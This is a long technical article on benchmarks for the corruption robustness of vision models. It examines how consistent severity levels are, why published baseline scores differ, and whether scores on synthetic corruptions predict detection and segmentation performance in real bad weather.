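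Much of the robustness carries over when backbones are frozen. DeepAug+ reduces the overall loss by more than a third in both tasks. The losses Yamada and Otani report are best compared only with one another, because their formula averages over corruptions without mentioning severity levels, and the losses are much smaller than the 50% that Michaelis and colleagues found for Mask R-CNN.

Developers usually train the whole network because this gives better clean accuracy, and Yamada and Otani did so in a second experiment. The two robust ResNets still lost less than the ordinary one. Swin-T now lost the least in both tasks, even though DeepAug+ was the most robust of the four on ImageNet-C. When they instead trained the backbones to classify CIFAR-10's small images, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust.

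Yamada and Otani propose that further training can overwrite robustness stored in a network's weights, but not robustness that comes from its architecture. Another test partly supports this. When they retrained a robust ResNet-50 with a lower learning rate, it lost a smaller share of its score to corruption, though its clean accuracy was also lower.

The experiment doesn't prove that Swin-T leads because of its transformer architecture. Swin's usual ImageNet training includes strong data augmentation, even if it isn't meant to improve robustness to corruption. Such training can make a convolutional network much more robust too. Yang and colleagues report that a modern training recipe lowers ResNet-50's corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 66.5. Yamada and Otani also measure robustness by the share of the clean score lost, so if two models lose the same number of points, the one with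 the higher clean score looks more robust.

Model size and pretraining data also matter. Larger Swin models generally lost a smaller share of their performance on corrupted images, but Swin-Base did worse than the smaller Swin-Small when both were pretrained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. Swin-Base lost less than Swin-Small in segmentation when it was pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k.

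Adversarially trained models showed the clearest mismatch between robustness on ImageNet-C and robustness on the other tasks. Yamada and Otani compared four ResNet-50s trained to resist attacks of different strengths. The one trained against the weakest attacks was the most robust on ImageNet-C, but corruption took away the largest share of its score on both COCO and ADE20K. The others lost smaller shares partly because their clean scores were lower, so they weren't necessarily better detectors or segmentation networks. A developer choosing among these backbones would need their clean and corrupted scores on the actual task.

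## Are severity levels and published scores comparable?

Two detectors tested on the same corrupted images can be compared fairly. Comparisons across corruptions, datasets or papers are much less reliable, because "level 3" has no fixed meaning and tests with the same name can differ considerably.

### The measured strength of each level

Becker and colleagues measured how much each corruption changes COCO images at every severity level. Besides PSNR, they used LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a measure designed to reflect how different two pictures look to a person. A pretrained image network processes both pictures, and LPIPS compares the resulting features instead of the pixel values:

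$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p}\left\|u_l\odot\left(f_{l,p}(x)-f_{l,p}(y)\right)\right\|^2$$

Here $f_{l,p}$ is the feature vector at position $p$ in layer $l$, scaled to unit length, and $N_l$ is the number of positions in that layer. The weights $u_l$ come from people's judgements about which of two distorted pictures looks more like the original. Identical pictures have an LPIPS of 0, and higher values mean a bigger difference.

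| Corruption | Measure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| elastic transform | PSNR (dB) | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| | LPIPS | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| saturate | PSNR (dB) | 22.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| | LPIPS | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| frost | PSNR (dB) | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| | LPIPS | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
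| spatter | PSNR (dB) | 38.7 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| | LPIPS | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| JPEG compression | PSNR (dB) | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| | LPIPS | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

A higher severity level doesn't always mean more damage. The elastic transform is strongest at levels 1 and 2, where it skews the whole image. Saturate has the same PSNR at levels 1 and 3, and a lower LPIPS at level 3. For frost, PSNR rises slightly from level 3 to level 4, probably because the function gives the photograph less weight but adds the same amount of ice, so the result is less overexposed.

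The steps between severity levels are also uneven. Spatter's PSNR drops by 14 dB from level 1 to level 2, so the typical pixel error grows fivefold. From level 2 to level 5, PSNR drops by only another 8 dB.

The order of the severity levels doesn't affect mPC, which averages over all five, but it matters for tests that use a single level. For saturate and the elastic transform, level 3 is the mildest of the five by LPIPS, even though it is the middle of the scale.

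Different corruptions at the same level differ even more. At level 3, the typical pixel error is 12 on the 0–255 scale for JPEG compression and 83 for frost. By PSNR, JPEG compression at level 5 does less damage than Gaussian noise at level 1 (24.4 dB compared with 22.3). By LPIPS it does more (0.42 compared with 0.33), so their ranking depends on the measure.

The paper also reports 1 − SSIM, which is 0 for identical images, but some of the values look wrong. The value for the strongest Gaussian noise is only 0.067. Two versions of Gaussian blur have nearly the same PSNR at their strongest settings, but their 1 − SSIM values are 0.032 and 0.393.

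### COCO-Degradation

Becker and colleagues built their COCO-Degradation test to compare distortions studied in different research traditions. They label each distortion by its cause (the environment, the lens or sensor, image processing, or data transfer) and by its visible effect, such as noise or blur. Blur from a badly focused lens can look like blur from a camera's smoothing software, but the two vary differently across the image and occur in different circumstances.

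The two versions of Gaussian blur in the test show how little a level number says on its own. One belongs to the extended ImageNet-C set, and the other comes from research on image quality. Their PSNR in dB is:

| Version of Gaussian blur | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C set | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| image-quality set | no change | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |

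Level 3 of the image-quality version is about as strong as level 1 of the other version, and level 4 is about as strong as level 2. Designers of image-quality tests space their levels by what people notice.

The ImageNet-C corruptions harm detectors more than the image-quality distortions do at the same level, but Becker and colleagues' measurements cast some doubt on the size of the difference. Five of the 24 image-quality distortions, including impulse noise and quantisation, have a PSNR of 50 dB at every level, the value the paper gives for practically unchanged images. JPEG compression in the same set has a PSNR of 0.5 dB at level 5, a typical error of 94% of the full range of pixel values. No compression does that to a photograph, so the function or the measurement probably contains a mistake. If the detector tests used the same functions, part of the difference comes from distortions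 that did almost nothing.

Their software library, imdeg, can also match strengths across sets. It measures the five levels of a function on a small number of images (50 in the example code) and picks the level closest to a requested strength. The match can be rough because there are only five levels. If the requested strength exceeds that of the strongest level, imdeg returns the strongest level.

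### Objects that move while their boxes stay put

The elastic transform moves objects but not their ground-truth boxes. The effect is small in the Cityscapes-C detection scores that Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) report in *Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection*. Their ordinary Faster R-CNN has an AP of 42.2% on clean images and 40.1% under the elastic transform, averaged over the five severity levels. This is the smallest loss for any of the 15 corruptions, and it lowers mPC by only 0.14 points.

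The loss is too small for the transform that Becker and colleagues measured. An average loss of 2.1 points means a total of 10.5 over five levels, so even at level 2 the AP should be at least 31.7%. A skew that moves many pedestrians and cars by a large part of their own width would reduce the AP much further. The two groups most likely ran different functions under the same name, with a milder one in the detection test. If so, the large label error at levels 1 and 2 affects only tests that use the original ImageNet-C settings.

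Zoom blur has a similar problem. Suppose a pedestrian near the horizon occupies the strip from 400 to 450 pixels to the right of the image centre. At level 5, zoom blur smears them outwards as far as 585 pixels. The copy in the middle of the smear lies between 460 and 517 pixels and doesn't overlap the true box. Even at level 1, the middle copy has an IoU of only about 0.4 with the true box. The original copy remains at the inner end of the smear, but a detector that places its box around the middle copy gets no credit.

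Lee and colleagues' detector scores 2.1% under zoom blur, compared with 16.5% to 18.3% under the other three blurs. The scores don't show how much of this loss is due to misplaced ground-truth boxes rather than the blur itself. Researchers could estimate each share by moving the ground-truth boxes to the middle of the smear and rescoring the same predictions.

Glass blur hardly has this problem because it swaps pixels in random directions over distances of up to four pixels, which makes edges ragged but leaves the object as a whole in place. At most, this should lower scores by a few points on small objects at the strictest IoU thresholds.

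Kamann and Rother's segmentation test avoids most of these errors, because it includes neither zoom blur nor the elastic transform.

### The same blur on a larger picture

Most blurs have a fixed width in pixels, so relative to image size they are milder on a 2,048-pixel-wide Cityscapes frame than on a 224-pixel-wide ImageNet-C image. The same is true of pixelation and JPEG compression, which work on small blocks of fixed size. But zoom blur grows with the image. At level 5, its streaks reach up to 34 pixels along the horizontal midline of an ImageNet-C image, while in a Cityscapes frame it smears a detail 800 pixels from the centre over 240 pixels. This may be another reason zoom blur does so much more harm than the other blurs in Lee and colleagues' results.

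Enlarging the blur in proportion to the image wouldn't be enough to make severity levels comparable. Scaled to the height of a Cityscapes frame, the strongest defocus blur would be about 96 pixels wide instead of 21, enough to erase most pedestrians. ImageNet pictures usually show one large object, so a blur that covers the same share of the frame can be mild for that object but severe for a distant person. The right scale also depends on the cause of the corruption, because an unfocused lens spreads each point of light over a fixed share of the picture regardless of pixel count, whereas sensor noise varies from pixel to pixel.

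The size at which the model receives the image also affects severity. If a tester corrupts a full Cityscapes frame and then shrinks it to a width of 640 pixels, each new pixel averages about ten old ones. This reduces the standard deviation of level 5 Gaussian noise from 0.38 to about 0.12, the setting for level 2. The radius of the strongest defocus blur shrinks from 10 pixels to 3, the setting for level 1. Michaelis and colleagues tested Cityscapes at its full height of 1,024 pixels, so a test on frames shrunk this way would be easier than theirs.

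### Different tests under the same names

Becker and colleagues list several tests that differ from the original COCO-C but reuse its name or its corruptions. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) give each image one corruption at one level, working through the types in turn. With 19 corruptions and five levels, each combination would get about 53 of the 5,000 COCO validation images. Beghdadi, Mallem and Beji (2022) combine distortions of the whole image with local ones.

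When each image has only one corruption, ranking the boxes from all corruptions in one list can give a considerably different AP from averaging the AP of each corruption. Suppose the foggy images contain two cars, which a detector finds with confidences of 60% and 50%. The noisy images also contain two cars, but the detector misses both and reports two false alarms at 90%. If each corruption is scored separately, the AP50 is 100% for fog and 0% for noise, an average of 50%. If all the boxes are ranked together, the false alarms come first, and the AP50 is (1/3 + 2/4) / 4 = 21%.

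AP also tends to fall as a test set grows, according to Michaelis and colleagues, who used sets of equal size when they compared weather conditions. A score on a subset of COCO-C is therefore not a reliable estimate of the score on the full set.

Other tests use the same images but different rules. *SimROD* (Ramamonjison, 2021) reports results on Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C for detectors adapted with images from the target domain. These detectors have already seen the kind of corruption they are tested on, which the original rules forbid. Scores are even harder to compare when researchers define their own severity levels, as Hamscher and colleagues did for segmentation.

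Lee and colleagues also use the name mPC outside these benchmarks, for the average over four conditions, such as rainy nights, in the Diverse Weather Dataset. *PhysAug* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does the same. It reports a baseline mPC of 30.2 on that dataset, although the four scores it lists for the baseline average 28.6.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead simulate faults in the camera. According to Becker and colleagues, these versions of COCO-C and BDD100K-C cover damage to the camera itself, such as a broken focus motor, and faults in its image processing and electronics. An engineer can relate such a test to a particular component, which is difficult with elastic transforms or glass blur.

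Severity levels can be irregular even when a corruption has a named physical cause. In COCO-Degradation, images with a fault in gamma correction, which adjusts the brightness curve, have a PSNR of 14.5 dB at level 1, 29.8 dB at level 2 and 16.6 dB at level 3. Images from a simulated broken sensor have a PSNR of about 19.1 dB at all five levels. Becker and colleagues wrote their own versions of these functions from the descriptions in the original paper because they found no software licence for the code, so the irregularities may not exist in the original.

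### Why one detector has two scores

HyperAI's leaderboard *Robust Object Detection On Cityscapes* lists Faster R-CNN with an mPC of 12.2, the figure from the 2019 benchmark paper. Lee and colleagues report 15.4 for the same detector. Both models used a ResNet-50 backbone with a feature pyramid and were trained without extra augmentation for robustness, and both scores are averages over 15 corruptions and five severity levels.

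| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelis and colleagues | 36.4% | 12.2% | 33.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | 42.2% | 15.4% | 36.5% |

Lee and colleagues' detector scores 5.8 points higher than the 2019 detector on clean images. If it kept the same share of its clean score under corruption as the 2019 detector, its mPC would be 14.1. Higher clean accuracy could therefore account for 1.9 of the 3.2 points between the two detectors' mPC scores.

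The most likely cause is that Lee and colleagues started from a detector already trained on COCO. Their software, *OA-DG*, is a modified copy of the mmdetection toolbox. The toolbox's standard settings file, *faster rcnn r50 fpn 1x cityscapes*, loads COCO weights before training on Cityscapes "for better, more stable performance". COCO contains seven of the eight object classes scored in Cityscapes and has about 40 times as many training images. According to the toolbox's *Cityscapes Dataset* page, this setup gives an AP of 40.3% on clean images.

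Michaelis and colleagues describe their Cityscapes training without mentioning COCO weights. Their learning rate matches the toolbox's after adjusting for batch size, and both recipes run for 64 passes over the training data. However, they lowered the learning rate after 48 passes instead of 56. According to a comment in the settings file, lowering it after 48 gives worse results, which may explain a small part of the difference.

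The COCO explanation is an inference, and it leaves unexplained the 1.9-point gap between the toolbox's 40.3% and Lee and colleagues' 42.2%. Training with the same code, once from COCO weights and once without them, would show whether it is right. Xu and colleagues appear to use the same baseline as Lee and colleagues. They report a gain of 7.2 points, and the OpenCodePapers leaderboard *robust object detection on cityscapes* lists their method with an mPC of 22.6, which implies a baseline of 15.4.

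The two baselines can distort comparisons between methods. Lee and colleagues' results include a detector trained on stylised images, with a clean AP of 36.3% and an mPC of 17.2%. These figures are identical to those of the combined model from 2019, so the row probably comes from that experiment. Compared with the baseline in the same table, which has 42.2% and 15.4%, stylised training seems to lower clean AP by 5.9 points and raise mPC by only 1.8, and Lee and colleagues criticise it for the drop in clean AP. Compared with its own baseline, it lowers clean AP by 0.1 points and raises mPC by 5.0. Lee and colleagues' own augmentation method, OA-Mix, raises mPC by 5.4, so the two methods' gains are much closer than they appear in the table.

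Leaderboards hide such differences. OpenCodePapers ranks detectors built on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by mPC alongside OA-DG and PhysAug, which use ResNet-50. A higher rank can therefore reflect a better training method, a stronger backbone or a better starting point.

### Training that resembles the test

The benchmark's rules forbid training on the 15 test corruptions, but many ordinary augmentations are close relatives of them. Photometric distortion, for example, randomly changes the brightness, contrast and colours of training images. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, it raises mPC from 15.4 to 16.9, with most of the gain in a few corruptions:

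| Corruption | Standard training (AP) | With photometric distortion (AP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| brightness | 32.0 | 39.1 | 7.1 |
| fog | 29.8 | 36.0 | 6.2 |
| frost | 12.3 | 16.5 | 4.2 |
| contrast | 24.1 | 27.1 | 3.0 |
| average of the other 11 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 0.2 |

Brightness, fog, frost and contrast account for nearly 90% of the total gain. All four change brightness or contrast across much of the image, as the augmentation does. The detector now handles this kind of change better, but its mPC is weak evidence of how well it would handle an unrelated kind.

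The overlap can be harder to spot in newer methods. Xu and colleagues base PhysAug on the physics of light in the atmosphere. One step adds a constant of up to 0.1 to the image to imitate scattered light, much as the brightness corruption adds 0.1 at level 1. Another multiplies wave patterns by random values, which, as the formula is written, gives something like pixel noise. Both steps train the model on images similar to the corrupted test images, though neither copies a test corruption.

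Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) addressed this problem for classification. According to Becker and colleagues, Mintun's team assembled ten corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C, to test how much such differences matter. A method that improves results on the 15 standard corruptions but not on the ten new ones has probably learned something specific to the benchmark. A similar set for detection would show which gains on Cityscapes-C are general.

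### What a paper should state

Becker and colleagues recommend that papers name the corruption software, its severity settings, the way images were selected and the measured strength of the damage. The differences between the two Faster R-CNN baselines suggest several additions. For a score to be comparable, a paper should state:

- the test images, the software version and the random seed, or the location of the finished corrupted images
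- the corruptions and levels, and whether every image receives all of them
- the image size when the corruption is applied and when the model receives the image
- whether the labels move with the objects
- the model's starting weights, training schedule and augmentations
- the clean score, mPC and score for each corruption, both for the new model and for a baseline trained in the same way

Defenders of the fixed levels can argue that a benchmark doesn't need evenly spaced levels to rank models, as long as every model is tested at the same levels. Fixed settings also keep old results usable and stop researchers from choosing strengths that suit their own method. Becker and colleagues themselves keep the original levels and add measurements to them.

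There is no obvious replacement either. Fog and JPEG compression have nearly the same average LPIPS on COCO (0.30 and 0.31), yet Lee and colleagues' detector has an AP of 29.8% under fog and 15.1% under JPEG compression on Cityscapes. Brightness at level 3 and Gaussian noise at level 4 have similar PSNR, but the detector's average AP is 32.0% under brightness and 0.5% under Gaussian noise.

This is a good defence of ranking models on identical images, as long as readers remember that the chosen corruption strengths affect the ranking. A detector that copes well with fog benefits if the fog is strong enough to make other detectors fail. The defence doesn't support claims that a model is "robust up to level 3", or that it handles snow better than blur because it scores higher on snow at the same level.

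## Do the scores predict performance in real bad weather?

Models that score well on synthetic corruptions also tend to score well on photographs of real bad weather. The benchmarks are much worse at predicting how much accuracy a model will lose in those conditions, and some of their weather corruptions hardly predict performance in the weather they imitate. The best evidence comes from segmentation, and there is little evidence for object detectors.

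### Real rain, snow and darkness

Michaelis and colleagues ran a first test in the paper that introduced the detection benchmarks. They used BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos labeled by weather and time of day. The frame ten seconds into each video has bounding boxes. They trained Faster R-CNN on frames labeled "clear" and tested it on 725 clear, 725 rainy and 725 snowy frames. In a second experiment, they trained it on daytime frames and tested it on daytime and nighttime frames.

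They repeated both experiments with the three training sets from their benchmark tests: ordinary images (standard), repainted images (stylised) and both (combined). The table gives each detector's AP and, in brackets, the share of its clear-weather or daytime AP that it keeps.

| Training images | Clear | Rain | Snow | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 27.8 | 27.6 (99%) | 23.6 (85%) | 30.0 | 21.5 (72%) |
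| stylised | 20.9 | 21.0 (100%) | 18.7 (89%) | 24.0 | 16.8 (70%) |
| combined | 27.7 | 28.0 (101%) | 24.2 (87%) | 30.0 | 22.5 (75%) |

Rain doesn't appear to lower scores, and the combined model even scores slightly higher in rain than in clear weather. Michaelis and colleagues point out that many of the "rainy" frames show only wet roads. They don't mention matching the three weather sets, which show different streets, for traffic or time of day, so the drop in snow may partly reflect harder scenes.

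Combined training raises AP in rain, snow and darkness, as it does on all three synthetic benchmarks. Michaelis and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness to synthetic corruptions is connected to robustness to natural ones. But combined training improves the score on Cityscapes-C (detection) by 41%, and the scores in real rain, snow and darkness by only 1% to 5%. With 725 images per set, the gains of 0.4 points in rain and 0.6 in snow could easily be due to chance.

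The stylised model's ranking depends on the benchmark. It beats the standard model on Pascal-C and Cityscapes-C (detection) but loses to it on COCO-C. On BDD100K, it scores 5 to 7 points below the standard model in rain, snow and darkness. Only COCO-C predicts this order, even though Cityscapes-C is the benchmark made from street scenes. The stylised model also has the highest rPC on all three benchmarks, but it keeps the smallest share of its AP at night.

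This comparison covers one detector with three training sets. A random guess would put three models in the right order one time in six.

### Simulated fog on real streets

The BDD100K validation set contains only 13 foggy images, so Michaelis and colleagues used Foggy Cityscapes, whose simulated fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The fog comes in three densities. An object loses 95% of its contrast at about 600 metres in the lightest fog, 300 metres in the medium fog and 150 metres in the densest.

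| Training images | Clean AP | Fog, 600 m | Fog, 300 m | Fog, 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 36.4 | 30.2 (83%) | 25.1 (69%) | 18.7 (51%) |
| stylised | 28.5 | 26.2 (92%) | 24.7 (87%) | 22.5 (79%) |
| combined | 36.3 | 32.2 (89%) | 29.9 (82%) | 26.2 (72%) |

The results in the thickest fog closely match those on Cityscapes-C (detection). The three models rank in the same order, and combined training improves the standard model's score by 40%, compared with 41% on the benchmark. In the two thinner fogs, the standard model still outperforms the stylised one.

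Foggy Cityscapes has the advantage over BDD100K that only the fog changes. But it is also simulated, using the same 500 photographs as Cityscapes-C. The close match shows that two ways of altering these photographs give similar results, but it is weaker evidence about performance in real fog.

### A test with 26 segmentation networks

Agnihotri and colleagues compared synthetic and real conditions across many more models, listing 26 combinations of architecture and backbone trained on Cityscapes. They measured each network's mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images under the 15 corruptions at level 3, and also tested it on ACDC, which contains photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness on streets similar to those in Cityscapes. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores.

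The next table gives their correlations, where 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The last two columns are calculated from the correlations. The first gives the 95% confidence range for 26 independent models. The second gives the chance that, of two randomly chosen models, the one that does better in the synthetic test also does better in the real one, assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Guessing would give 50%.

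| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | 95% range | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| snow | snow | 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| frost | fog | 0.68 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 74% |
| fog | fog | 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| brightness | night | 0.27 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

The average over the 15 corruptions usually predicts which of two networks will do better in real bad conditions, but it would be wrong nearly a quarter of the time. GAM, the worst-case score, is a slightly better predictor. The link also holds for other measures of accuracy, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 for accuracy averaged over classes and 0.69 to 0.77 for the share of pixels labeled correctly.

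Scores on synthetic fog and brightness barely predict performance in real fog and at night, and the confidence intervals for both include zero. The true intervals are probably wider, because many of the 26 networks are different sizes of the same design. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that synthetic fog doesn't capture how the real atmosphere distorts an image, and that brightness is a poor model of night. The poor match with night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption only makes images lighter.

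Oddly, frost predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues hypothesize that a half-transparent layer of ice affects a network in much the same way as fog. Another possible explanation is that harsh corruptions separate robust networks from weak ones better than mild corruptions do. In Kamann and Rother's Cityscapes results, the mIoU of DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71 is 19% under snow, 20% under frost, 64% under fog and 68% under brightness. The correlations in the table fall in the same order, from snow to brightness. Harshness would also explain why synthetic snow works so well even though, as Agnihotri and colleagues note, it looks different from real snow to people.

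Repeating the study with stronger synthetic fog would test this explanation. Agnihotri and colleagues used only severity level 3 and say they lacked the resources to test other levels.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench*, from the same research group, repeats the ACDC comparison and argues more boldly that researchers don't need to collect images in real bad weather. It treats even the weak correlations for fog and brightness as support for synthetic tests. Agnihotri and colleagues count the same two corruptions as failures, which fits the numbers better.

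### What the correlations leave open

A correlation across models doesn't show how much accuracy they lose in real bad weather. Suppose three networks have an mIoU of 60%, 50% and 40% on corrupted images, and 30%, 25% and 20% in real fog. The correlation is 1, but every network scores half as high in fog as on the corrupted images. A carmaker that needs to know whether a network recognises enough pedestrians in fog still has to test it in real fog.

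The correlation could also arise because some networks are simply better than others. A network with high clean accuracy tends to score higher on any set of street scenes, whether synthetic or real. Agnihotri and colleagues correlate the raw mIoU scores and report no adjustment for clean accuracy. The usual adjustment is the partial correlation:

$$r_{sr\cdot c} = \frac{r_{sr} - r_{sc}\,r_{rc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{rc}^2)}}$$

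Here $r_{sr}$ is the correlation between the synthetic and real scores, and $r_{sc}$ and $r_{rc}$ are their respective correlations with the clean scores. The result depends heavily on $r_{sc}$ and $r_{rc}$, as the following calculation for $r_{sr} = 0.76$ shows.

| Correlation of both scores with clean accuracy | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.87 | 0.01 |

If clean accuracy correlated at 0.87 with both scores, a developer could skip the synthetic test and choose the network with the best clean score. The weak results for fog and brightness suggest that clean accuracy doesn't predict real performance that well. Both corruptions are mild, so a network's score under them should be fairly close to its clean score. If clean accuracy determined performance in real fog and at night, scores under these two corruptions should therefore predict it well, but they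 don't. This evidence is indirect, and calculating the partial correlation would be a better test.

A network may do worse on ACDC because of an unfamiliar camera or streets as well as the weather. Testing the same networks on clear-weather photographs of the ACDC streets would separate these effects.

### COCO-O and the case against synthetic damage

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, question whether simulated data can approximate real conditions. They argue that image synthesis can't easily change an object's pose or shape, and that it introduces artefacts not found in natural images. The first objection is fair for general robustness tests but matters less for bad weather, which usually leaves a car's shape unchanged. The second applies directly to simulated snow and fog.

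COCO-O, an alternative to COCO-C, contains 6,782 images from the internet with 26,624 labelled objects from COCO's 80 categories. The images belong to six groups: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects such as toys and origami, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone loses about 56% of its clean AP on COCO-O, compared with 50% on COCO-C.

The 56% is an average over all six groups, including sketches, so it doesn't measure performance in real weather alone. The detector's AP is 37.4% on ordinary COCO images, 25.1% on the weather photographs and 9.8% on sketches. It keeps 67% of its clean AP on the weather photographs, more than the 50% it keeps on COCO-C. This comparison is only approximate, because the weather photographs show different objects from the clean images.

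In the supplement to *COCO-O*, Mao and colleagues found that AP on COCO-C rises steadily with clean AP across detectors, but the trend on COCO-O is weaker. For example, Mask R-CNN with a ViT-B backbone has the highest clean AP of 25 detectors (51.6%) but comes eighth on COCO-O (24.3%). FIBER-B, which was trained on large numbers of images with text, has a slightly lower clean AP (49.5%) but comes first on COCO-O (33.7%).

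Mao and colleagues also calculate each detector's effective robustness (ER), its distance from the trend among 11 classic detectors:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \mathrm{AP}_{\text{COCO-O}} - 0.45\,\mathrm{AP}_{\text{COCO}}$$

ER is close to zero for most older designs. Changing the detection head shifts it by less than 1.1 points, while replacing ResNet-50 with PVTv2-B2, a transformer backbone, raises it by nearly 5 points. Michaelis and colleagues also found on COCO-C that a better backbone helps more than a better head, so the synthetic and natural test results are consistent.

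Five detector designs appear in both studies, so their scores on COCO-C can be compared directly with their scores in real weather. The clean scores differ slightly because the two groups used different trained models.

| Detector | Clean AP, Michaelis and colleagues | COCO-C (mPC) | Clean AP, Mao and colleagues | COCO-O weather AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 37.4 | 25.1 |
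| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 39.4 | 30.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101-32x4d | 40.1 | 22.3 | 41.2 | 31.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 27.8 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 36.5 | 25.9 |

Cascade R-CNN has a higher clean AP than Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 in both studies, but Faster R-CNN is ahead by 0.8 points on COCO-C and by 2.5 on the real weather photographs. For these two detectors, COCO-C predicted the ranking in real bad weather better than clean AP did.

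In nine of the ten possible pairs of the five detectors, the detector with the higher COCO-C score also scores higher on the weather photographs. The same holds for eight pairs when the detectors are compared by the clean AP from Mao and colleagues. With a difference of only one pair, it is far from certain that COCO-C is a better predictor than clean accuracy.

Mao and colleagues also tested a detector trained on stylised images, a method that helps on COCO-C. It scored 20.4% AP on COCO-O, compared with 16.4% for ordinary training, while its clean AP was 1.3 points lower. It isn't clear whether any of the gain came from the weather photographs, because Mao and colleagues don't break this result down by group. The gain may have come from COCO-O's paintings, cartoons and sketches, which resemble the stylised training images much more than a photograph of a snowstorm does.

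### Tests from 2026

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime frames from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. The largest loss of AP50 was 62.9%, at night. DETR kept the smallest share of its clear-weather score, an average of 69% across fog, rain, snow and night. DETR also falls below the trend line on COCO-O.

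The night result is much worse than the 28% loss that Michaelis and colleagues measured within BDD100K, which may be partly because Mahin and colleagues changed the dataset as well as the weather. Their scores also average over four classes, some of which are rare in ACDC. The fog images contain only 23 buses and the night images only 22 trucks, so a few missed vehicles can noticeably change the result.

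Mahin and colleagues didn't run the synthetic corruptions, so their study can't show whether Cityscapes-C or COCO-C would have predicted these losses. *GramLoop* (2026), which proposes a way to make detection and segmentation more robust without retraining, uses both kinds of test. It evaluates detectors on COCO-C, COCO-O and COCO-P (17 perturbations modelled on real conditions) and treats the three as complementary.

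Synthetic tests remain attractive partly because real images of bad weather are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a test set of real fog, has only 101 images.

### More realistic corruptions

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, tried to make synthetic damage more realistic by taking the distance of each object into account. Their fog follows the standard optical model

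$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

where $R$ is the clean image, $A$ the brightness of the fog, $d$ the distance in metres and $\beta$ the density. The transmission $t$ is the share of an object's light that reaches the camera, and light from the fog itself replaces the rest. Foggy Cityscapes uses the same decay with distance, while the fog in COCO-C ignores distance.

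Kar and colleagues treat blur similarly. For defocus blur, they divide the scene into layers by distance, keep one layer sharp and blur the others more with distance from it. For motion blur, they turn the image into a cloud of points in space, move a virtual camera through it and combine the views, so nearby objects smear more than distant ones. The full set has 20 corruptions, including new light sources and objects that hide one another.

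Most photographs have no distance data, so Kar and colleagues estimate it with a network called MiDaS, which lets them corrupt COCO images as well. MiDaS estimates which parts of a picture are nearer or farther, but not how many metres away they are, so a given fog setting does not correspond to a fixed density of real fog on these images.

The strength settings may not suit outdoor scenes either. Kar and colleagues set each level of their fog so that its average SSIM matched that of the same level of the ordinary fog on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes. A fog that halves the contrast of a wall 5 metres away leaves a car 50 metres away with 0.1% of its contrast. Unsuitable settings may partly explain why nearly all the detectors in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* failed under this type of fog.

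Kar and colleagues report that their 3D corruptions expose much the same weaknesses as resource-intensive photorealistic simulations, but both kinds of image are synthetic. Their main experiments also test models that estimate depth and surface direction, not object detectors. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* recommends the ordinary corruptions for most comparisons because they take less computation and detectors' average scores on the two sets rise together. Neither study tests whether 3D fog predicts performance in real fog better than ordinary synthetic fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues plan to add the 3D corruptions to their comparison.

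Another approach is to adjust synthetic weather until it resembles real photographs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, measures two visual properties of real rain and two of real snow, and requires each level of its synthetic weather to fall within the range of the middle 80% of real images. This approach would rule out implausibly strong fog or snow, which COCO-C is often criticized for. But *CrowdCC* acknowledges that matching a few visual properties doesn't show that the models would rank in the same order in real weather.
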